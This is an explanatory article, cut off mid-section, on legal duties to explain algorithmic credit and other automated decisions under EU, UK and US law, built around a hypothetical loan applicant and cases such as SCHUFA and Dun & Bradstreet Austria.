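# Simplified explanations of algorithmic decisions: the duty to explain, responsibility and legal liability

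## What does it mean to simplify an algorithm for its users?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use software to score, rank and categorize people. Some of this software is used for decision support, which means a person should weigh its output before deciding. Other software makes automated decisions, in which no person takes a meaningful part. In both cases, the people concerned almost never see the algorithm. They get a simplified explanation, a short account of the decision that leaves out, groups or replaces parts of the algorithm. Laws in the European Union and the United States require such explanations in many settings, but how much an explanation may omit and who is responsible when it is wrong remain disputed.

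Suppose Ines, who has worked for the same employer for five years, applies to her bank for a car loan. The bank's scoring software, bought from a specialist company, uses 120 facts about her. Some come from her application form (income, time in her job, time at her address), some from her current account, and many from a credit bureau, a business that collects records of people's debts and repayments. The company built the software's core model by running a learning program on the records of past borrowers. The model turns the facts about Ines into one number, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. Her number falls just below the bank's cut-off.

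A separate program then estimates which facts lowered the number most, discards all but a handful, merges eleven credit-bureau entries under one heading and replaces each remaining item with a stock phrase. A loan officer sees the number, a red flag and the phrases on a screen. The officer has the authority to overrule the flag but does not. Two days later Ines reads that the bank cannot offer her the loan, and that the main reasons were "length of employment" and "existing credit commitments".

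### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Four parties have a stake in those two phrases. The software company is the provider, which builds or sells the system. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system to make or inform decisions. The loan officer is the professional user, who reads the output and acts on it. Ines is the affected person.

For the most part, the officer needs to check whether the flag makes sense for this customer, and the provider's engineers need to check whether the model has a fault. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a study of credit scoring under EU law, reports that banks value models their own experts can interpret mainly because this helps them improve the models, and much less for the customer's sake.

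*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help an affected person understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. Suppose that a model marked an applicant down chiefly for her age. Telling her this could support a discrimination claim, but she cannot change her age. Advice to cancel two credit cards would be far more useful to her as a borrower, but it would conceal that the decision depended largely on something outside her control. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns of this problem with such advice generally.

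If the refusal was wrong, a court, a regulator or Ines's lawyer will also want to know who was to blame, and a list of inputs does not show that. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes this point about accountability in general, calling for explanations that show what each human decision-maker contributed to the outcome. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, observe that a harmed person's lawyer may be unable to audit a system or to understand the audit data. They add that companies have a commercial reason to build explanations that help the decision-maker, but little reason to build ones that help the person affected by the decision.

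### Four ways to simplify, and what each can lose

Explanations have to leave things out, because a model may take in hundreds of facts and a letter that went through them all would be useless to most readers. But an applicant will act on what the letter contains and feel free to change anything else. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who is told to raise her income and reduce her debt, but isn't told to stay in her job. She moves to a better-paid one, her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. Ines could make the same mistake by moving to a cheaper flat to pay off her debts, if time at her address also counts. Omission also gives the deployer some power, because it chooses what to include. A bank could, for instance, advise an applicant on how to qualify for the interest rate that earns the bank the most.

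Grouping deprives Ines of a different kind of information. The heading "Existing credit commitments" covers eleven entries, including a store card that she closed two years ago. If the letter had listed the entries, she would have spotted the error at once. She can't see it under the heading, which she has no reason to doubt because she does have debts.

The program that picked Ines's reasons may also have taken them from a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. This technique is common, but it can miss the real basis of the decision. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) criticize such post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact for a model nobody can read directly. They argue that these explanations are not unique, because different programs can produce different reasons for the same refusal. They also argue that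 the explanations are not sincere and come too late to have played any part in the decision. In their view, blame depends on the motives someone actually had, so such reasons cannot support it. They would prefer deployers to use models simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, even though this sometimes reduces accuracy. Their case is strongest on blame. A surrogate might answer Ines's practical question well enough if it closely matches the model in cases like hers, although Babic and Cohen also doubt that post-hoc explanations help people much in deciding what to do.

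The last step is to turn numbers into words. The phrase "length of employment" doesn't tell Ines whether five years is too short or too long. Barocas and colleagues point out that a model could favour people with two to four years in their job and mark down those with five or more. The official interpretation of the US credit rules accepts wording as bare as this.

More exact wording can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests raising the balance to $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also do and that turning 34 makes no difference, but the advice establishes only that she would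 pass with exactly $14,000 at the same age and income. The paper proposes attaching a card that sets out how far the advice holds. In its worked example, on German credit data, an applicant learns from the card that the advice to build up savings stays valid as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of her dependants could invalidate it. The provider, rather than the reader, then has to work out what the explanation means.

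### One decision or the whole system

A bank can simplify its explanation of why it refused Ines, or its explanation of how the scoring system treats applicants in general. Computer scientists call these local and global explanations. Confusing them misleads people. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight across all applicants, but credit history decides one particular application. If the bank sent that applicant the general weights, she would work on her income instead of her credit history. A regulator looking for discrimination, however, may learn little from any single case and need the global explanation.

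### Causes and justifications

Both kinds of account explain what caused the model's output, but they do not show that the same facts cause people to repay or default. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who trusts people born under Capricorn. The birth sign explains his trust, in the sense that he would not have trusted the same person born in another month, and this explanation is true whether or not birth signs have anything to do with honesty.

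Unlike an explanation alone, a justification gives reasons why a decision is acceptable under a rule. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats the explanation as one component of the justification. The explanation identifies the factors that led to the decision, and the justification adds why the decision was right. According to Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, readers usually get from one to the other by intuition. If Ines had missed six payments, the bank would not need to spell out why that matters to a lender. If the model had instead marked her down for the hour at which she filled in the form, the explanation would be just as complete, but nobody could judge from it whether the refusal was reasonable. Lenders value machine learning partly because it finds patterns of this sort. Selbst and Barocas therefore want deployers to document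 how they built a model and why they made the choices they did, so that others have something to assess when intuition is not enough.

Górski goes further and argues that consumers should receive a justification, with technical explanation left to the technicians. He notes that people ask a judge for the facts, the legal provisions and the argument that connects them, not for the firing pattern of her neurons. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge who writes reasons adopts them, and an appeal court can test the judgment against them. Neither is true of a bank that writes reasons for a number it does not understand. Górski suggests that a language model, backed by a layer of logical rules, could draft these justifications, but he concedes that language models invent facts. Without a correct causal account, the justification could read well yet give reasons on which the decision did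 not rest. That is a good reason to keep the explanation inside the justification, as *The Case Against Explainability* does.

### Explaining without opening the system

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), by a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard University, made the early argument that people can demand at least the causal part of an explanation from a system too complex to read. It started from what US law already requires human decision-makers to explain, which it reduced to three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike.

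None of these requires a view of the system's inner workings. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can run the system again with only the race changed and compare the results. If they differ, race played a part, which is all the law needs to establish. The test doesn't reveal the provider's trade secrets. The group concluded that explanation is distinct from transparency, and that regulators should treat the explaining program as a separate product from the system it explains. Regulators can then measure how often the two agree when the inputs change slightly, and could require agreement in a set share of cases. Wachter and colleagues reached a similar position in the same year, with statements of the form "refused at an income of £30,000, accepted at £45,000".

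Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a program that explains an algorithm's decisions can only use terms that somebody has defined and measured. A clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables where a doctor would speak of sepsis, and connecting the two requires examples that include both the variables and a label for sepsis. Without a record of applicants' ages, nobody can test whether shopping habits are serving as a proxy for age. The system must also be designed to store the information needed to reconstruct a decision later, which people do more or less automatically.

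Günther and colleagues show how a random forest, a popular type of model for data in tables, can break one premise of the group's 2017 argument. The group assumed that developers already train models to behave fairly simply around any given case, so that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. Günther and colleagues stress that the person reading the explanation cannot tell when this assumption fails. The core of the 2017 argument still holds, because rerunning the system with one fact changed gives a true answer about that change. But generalising from that answer is much less safe, and Ines has to generalise to plan her next application.

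### A working classification

A deployer might explain more than the reasons for an outcome. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes six types of explanation. It drew up the list with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

| Type | What it covers | In Ines's case |
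|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the outcome, in plain language | Which facts lowered her number, and in which direction |
| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The software company, the bank's lending team, a contact for review |
| Data | What data went into the decision and into building the model | The eleven bureau entries, including the closed store card |
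| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether this person received equal treatment | How applicants with similar records fared |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | How often the model misjudges borrowers |
| Impact | How the organisation weighs and monitors effects on people and society | What refusals do to applicants' access to credit |

Each type has a process side, which concerns how the organisation designed and governs the system, and an outcome side, which concerns the particular decision. The ICO asks organisations to choose among the six types according to the setting and the audience, whether staff, affected people or auditors, and does not expect them to give everyone all six. Ines's letter gives only a thin rationale explanation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations more coarsely into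 factual, normative, actionable and institutional ones, and warns that supplying one does not automatically satisfy the need for the others.

### Duty, liability and responsibility

Settling who is at fault requires separating three legal ideas. A duty to explain is an obligation to give someone an account of a decision. Liability determines who pays compensation or suffers a sanction. Responsibility concerns who is answerable, meaning whose conduct is open to question and who can fairly be blamed.

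In the loan case, the duty to explain, legal liability and responsibility can fall on three different parties. Suppose a programming fault in the explaining software caused the letter refusing Ines a loan to cite "length of employment" when missed payments had weighed far more. The bank had the duty to explain. US credit law places that duty on the creditor, and Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, places its own version on the deployer, which here is also the bank. The software's provider may end up bearing the cost if the bank compensates Ines and then recovers the money under their contract. Suppose also that the loan officer had opened Ines's full file, seen that the stated reason made no sense, and let the refusal stand. The officer might then bear the most responsibility.

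Liability can arise without an explanation. Under US product liability law, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer arrived at the design. An algorithm can also come under full scrutiny without anyone being held liable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which surveys 168 legal cases in 19 jurisdictions, includes six such cases against online platforms. The claimants lost all six on doctrinal grounds, chiefly Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

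Mansi and colleagues observe that decision-support tools shift power towards the organisations that deploy them, while the people who work with the tools often remain accountable or liable for the result. A loan officer who had only the number, the red flag and a few stock phrases to go on would have little say in the decision but could still be held responsible for it.

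## Which decisions must be explained, by whom and to whom?

Ines's right to an explanation of her refusal depends mostly on how much of the decision the software made. Three EU laws set different thresholds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers any credit check that "involves" it. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person also weighed other things. The United States has no general rule. Lenders there must give refused applicants their reasons, but most other organisations that use algorithms have owed people much less, and Colorado and California are only now changing that.

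### Decisions made "solely" by machine

GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's personal data. In lending this is usually the deployer, though a credit bureau is a controller too. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the controller, if a law authorises the decision and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

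The rights to information depend on the same definition. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers that make such decisions to tell people so around the time they obtain the data, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets a person request this information later. All three articles require this information "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so a controller may volunteer it in other cases but has a good argument for refusing.

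A bank could therefore try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee review the score before the letter went out. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes how far this used to work. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities required the employee to have the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if such an employee looked at each case individually, even if she tended to trust the machine too much.

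### The dispute over a right to explanation

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's preamble, but in none of these articles. The recital lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a statute but create no rights of their own.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Their article, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...*, distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a controller can give before a decision, from the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data. No decision exists at that point, so these articles can require only the general account.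 Article 15 repeats their wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read it the same way. They also noted that the European Parliament had tried to put a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version kept it only in the preamble.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least help her exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be kept separate from explaining a decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone with a full account of the model and her own data can work out why she got her result. This second argument is of little help to Ines, who could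 not work through a model with 120 inputs. The first is much stronger, because someone who doesn't know what to contest can make little use of a right to contest a decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the dispute in February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated process reached their result. The right applies only to automated decisions, so its scope depends on an earlier ruling about what counts as one.

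### The SCHUFA judgment

That ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which facts went into the score or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020.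 She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court worried that OQ could be left with a right to an explanation that nobody was able to give. If the lender alone makes the decision, the bureau does not have to explain its logic to her. The lender might have to, but it has received only a number and cannot explain how the bureau calculated it.

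The CJEU examined the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. The automation condition was easily met, because SCHUFA produced the score automatically and this was clearly profiling, the GDPR's term for the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

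The CJEU assessed the score's effects by looking at how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse credit to a consumer whose score is too low. The CJEU held that such a score affects the person at least significantly. Producing the score is therefore a decision in its own right where it plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. The Court added that any narrower reading would let the parties get around Article 22 and would open the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court.

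Under this reasoning, whether the processing was solely automated now depends on how the bureau made the score, and no bank employee takes part in that. The employee's conduct matters only as evidence of how much the score influences the decision. A bureau can't avoid Article 22 by pointing to a loan officer who rarely changes the outcome.

The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if the person never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The possible exception was a provision of German data protection law, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of scores, not their production. The law firm Michalsons reports that the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide that point.

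### Systems sold as decision support

According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), a British law firm's commentary, a company that generates scores can fall under Article 22 even though its customer takes the final decision. Calling the output advisory in the contract makes no difference. The supplier's legal position now depends on how its customers behave, which it may not know and cannot easily control. The same score could be an automated decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off but only information at a bank that reads every file.

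The ruling concerns credit bureaus, but nothing in the Court's account of what a decision is is specific to credit. If a recruitment company ranks applicants and its client interviews only the top twenty, an applicant in thirtieth place could argue that the ranking was itself the decision, whatever the client's personnel department did afterwards.

The argument that the score is itself the decision is harder to make where only two parties are involved. If Ines's bank runs the bought-in software on its own computers, the bank both calculates the score and refuses the loan, and the software company may never handle her data and so may not be a controller. Ines could still make the argument, given the broad meaning of "decision". But the Court relied partly on the gap that opens when a third party holds the information, and here she can put her questions to the organisation that has the model.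 A loan officer's careful reading of her file would probably count for more here than it did for SCHUFA. The Court also set no figure for a "determining role". Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but the Court did not say whether refusal in two-thirds of them would be.

Article 22 still has the wording that the Court interpreted. The European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, in a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus, but the EU's legislature has so far adopted only the part on AI. That part, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery, but not the GDPR. The German IT security company usd reports in its article *Digital Omnibus on AI* that other parts are still in the legislative process and that agreement is likely in the first half of 2027.

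### Credit checks that "involve" automated processing

For ordinary consumer loans, much of the argument over SCHUFA lost its practical importance on 20 November 2026, the date from which member states have to apply the national laws that implement Directive 2023/2225, the new Consumer Credit Directive. Under Article 18(8), whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask for a review.

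The duty applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, however much the loan officer contributed. A bank that feeds one automated score into a long discussion by its credit committee must still provide an explanation. The consumer doesn't have to show a serious effect on her life, and she can ask for one even if the bank granted the loan. The duty always falls on the creditor, which must obtain any information it needs from its suppliers. If it refuses the loan, it must also tell her that it used automated processing.

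The directive covers consumer credit only up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages, so a couple refused a home loan have to rely on the GDPR or the AI Act. Because it is a directive and not a regulation, Ines has to base her claim on her own country's law. Austria was still redrafting its consumer credit act when Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote their opinion in 2025.

### Decisions based on a high-risk system's output

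Article 86 of the AI Act extends the idea to other fields. It applies when a deployer takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, a schedule of sensitive uses. These include:

- admission to schools and universities, and the marking of students;
- recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers;
- public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of health and life insurance;
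- emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients;
- policing, migration and the courts.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Safety components of critical infrastructure are on the Annex III list of high-risk systems but fall outside Article 86. Most diagnostic software also falls outside it, because it usually counts as high-risk under the medical device rules in Annex I. A patient can therefore use Article 86 to ask about a hospital's triage system, but generally not about a program that reads her scans.

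The lawyers Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that the drafters made Article 86 wider than Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would cover decisions in which a human took part but relied on the machine. The SCHUFA judgment then widened Article 22 and removed much of the need for a separate right. They argue that "on the basis of" must still cover more than Article 22 does, because a legislature should not be taken to have passed a rule with no effect. They read the phrase as covering any use of a system that by its nature can significantly influence the outcome.

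That argument is weaker than it looks. Parliament proposed the article in June 2023, six months before SCHUFA, so any redundancy could be an accident of timing. Recital 171 also refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, which is a stricter test than significant influence. Wendehorst had herself recommended individual rights of this kind in an earlier opinion for the same ministry. Even so, the article contains neither "solely" nor "mainly", and a court would start from that wording.

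A system on the Annex III list can fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow task. Wendehorst and Dorffner would accept this exemption when it applies to the provider's system from the outset. But they would not let a deployer avoid explaining a decision by claiming that it had used a high-risk system only in a minor way, because deployers could then defeat the right to an explanation whenever they liked.

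Under its third paragraph, Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. If Ines can obtain an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive or Article 15 of the GDPR, she has to use that route. Article 86 therefore mainly covers decisions outside consumer credit in which a person exercised some real judgment, such as when a manager reads a productivity score before dismissing someone or a university considers an automated mark alongside an interview. The phrase "to the extent" may also allow partial claims. An applicant might get the logic of a score from a bureau under the GDPR and still ask the deployer, under Article 86, what else went into its decision.

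### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of those who build and use them. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives August 2026 as the general date of application and treats the high-risk rules as a separate, later step.

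In practice, hardly anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet, partly because it applies to "high-risk" systems and the provision that makes an Annex III system high-risk has been postponed. A claimant could reply that the Annex III list is already public.

The other, more serious reason is Article 111(2), which, as rewritten by the Omnibus, covers high-risk systems that came onto the market before the date on which Chapter III applies. The Act applies to the operators of such systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Article 111(2) makes an exception for prohibited practices, but Article 86 does not concern those. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, takes the cut-off for existing systems to be the new, later deadline. If that is right, every system in use in December 2026 counts as an existing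 system, and Ines has no claim under Article 86 against a bank that uses one.

A court could try to avoid this result by pointing to the recital on the change, which refers to giving providers enough time and letting them keep selling unchanged systems without new certification. Explaining a decision to one customer has little to do with either purpose. But the operative text exempts operators from the Act as a whole, and a recital cannot override it.

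The exemption will also continue after 2027 because, according to the same recital, later units of a type and model are exempt if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off. A bank could buy another copy of the same system in 2029 and still not have to explain its decisions under Article 86, as long as the provider had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final deadline for private deployers.

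The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Wendehorst and Dorffner see this notice as a natural complement to Article 86, since people cannot ask about a system they don't know was used. If objective signs, such as common practice in its industry, suggest that a deployer used such a system, they would require the deployer to give some account of how it reached its decision. They add that courts should not demand too much, because it is hard to prove that no system was used.

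### Why the United States has no general right

Congress has never passed a general statute on personal data or automated decisions. It has regulated particular sectors, usually after abuses there. Outside those sectors, a private company can ordinarily reject someone without giving a reason, whether a person or a program made the decision. The constitutional guarantee of due process restrains only governments.

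The strongest US federal duty to explain applies to credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to an adverse action notice, in which the creditor states its principal reasons. A refusal triggers this duty regardless of the technology used, so the lender does not have to determine whether its decision was "solely" automated.

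The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers jobs, insurance and tenancies, but it requires less explanation. A company that rejects someone because of a credit or background report must tell them which bureau supplied it. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. Congress thus requires companies to include in the notice much the same argument that SCHUFA made unsuccessfully.

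### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, noted in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and also affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Most decision-support systems meet this test, but tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review do not, provided they produce no score or inference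 that influences the result.

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has thirty days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The affected person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She can also ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The provider, which the statute calls the developer, must give the deployer the information it needs to comply. Some of the deployer's duties extend only as far as the provider has supplied that information, so the affected person is less protected if the provider does not cooperate. She cannot sue under the law herself, because only the state attorney general can enforce it.

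Colorado's law has large exceptions. It exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees and most health-care organisations covered by the federal medical privacy statute, except when they act as employers. Lenders can rely on their federal notice if it also contains what Colorado requires.

Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the draft of 11 August sets detailed standards for material influence and for meaningful human review, and extends duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, notes that the attorney general also asked for views on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on a vendor's tool. The CJEU faced the same problem in SCHUFA. The attorney general scheduled a public hearing on the draft for 26 October.

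The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and gives people a right to ask about the logic of the system and the outcome it produced for them. It applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's threshold is therefore close to "solely" as lawyers understood it before SCHUFA, while Colorado's is closer to Article 86.

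California's privacy statute also exempts some categories of data, including much of what banks hold under federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on financial regulation, points out that Colorado's law covers some data that California exempts, and predicts that the Colorado rules will therefore influence AI policy more widely.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

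The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. For most personal data, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions before they automate a significant decision. The stricter rules now apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records. A controller that automates a significant decision must give the person information about it and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

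The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, the controller has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but are not bound by it, so someone in OQ's position in Britain would still have to persuade a court that a credit bureau's score is a decision.

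### One loan officer under seven sets of rules

| Regime | Trigger | Who must explain | Who may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score that plays a determining role | The controller that makes the decision or the score | The person whose data it uses |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), from 20 November 2026 | A credit check that involves automated processing | The creditor | The consumer |
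| AI Act, Article 86, with little practical effect before 2 December 2027 | A decision with serious effects, based on a listed high-risk system's output | The deployer | The affected person |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal or other adverse action on credit, however made | The creditor | The applicant |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | An adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | The deployer, with information from the provider | The consumer, including workers and job applicants |
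| California, from 1 January 2027 | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | The business using the system | The consumer, including workers and job applicants |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The controller | The person whose data it uses |

Now suppose that an outside company calculates the score on its own servers and sends Ines's bank a number. The loan officer has full authority to depart from it, but in the past year she refused 98% of applicants who scored below the cut-off.

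Under the GDPR, Ines has a strong claim against the scoring company, because a low score leads to refusal almost every time, as it did in SCHUFA. The company could reply that the officer judges each file independently and usually happens to agree with the score. A rate of 98 refusals in every hundred is not enough to rule that out. It would help to know what the officer does when the score is withheld, or whether the two approvals in every hundred had anything in common. If the officer's review is a formality, the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, though the bank may be unable to explain the score.

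None of this affects Ines's rights under the Consumer Credit Directive. If she applied after 20 November 2026, the bank owes her an explanation because a machine calculated part of the assessment. Article 86 of the AI Act adds nothing for her, since the directive already gives her this right and the scoring system is old anyway.

A US bank would have to give her its principal reasons even if the officer had never seen a score. In Colorado it would also have to describe the part the score played, because a score that nearly always determines the decision easily meets the threshold of material influence. In California the officer's habits could matter a great deal, but the exemption for financial data would probably defeat her claim before anyone examined those habits.

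The outcome is least certain in Britain. The officer has the authority to disagree with the score and occasionally does, which suggests meaningful involvement. But the score drives almost every refusal, and the controller has to take that into account. Ines should win if the officer spends thirty seconds on each file. However, the bank may owe Ines no explanation under these articles if the officer spends twenty minutes and can point to the payslips and bank statements that persuaded her.

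## How much may an explanation leave out?

Laws that require an explanation differ in how much it must contain. The two phrases in Ines's letter, "length of employment" and "existing credit commitments", are probably too little under the GDPR but probably enough under US credit law, as long as they are true. Both systems let an organisation leave out most of its algorithm, but what it does say must describe the process it actually used.

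### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading EU ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

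The bureau had told CK that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic facts about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough, because CK could not understand from it how the bureau had predicted her behaviour. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city considered that the bureau had done its duty, although the bureau had added nothing to its explanation since losing the case.

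CK challenged the city's refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court saw clear signs that the bureau's brief account was also contrary to the facts. The information CK had received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the assessment made for the phone company had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

To decide what exactly the bureau had to do, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum it should disclose:

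- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value.

The intervals matter because they show which differences affect the score. If everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same points for age, a woman of 33 knows that turning 34 won't change hers. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

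### The procedure "actually applied"

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU began by comparing translations of the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. In paragraph 41 the CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. For "logic" it drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which use words meaning "procedure" and "principles".

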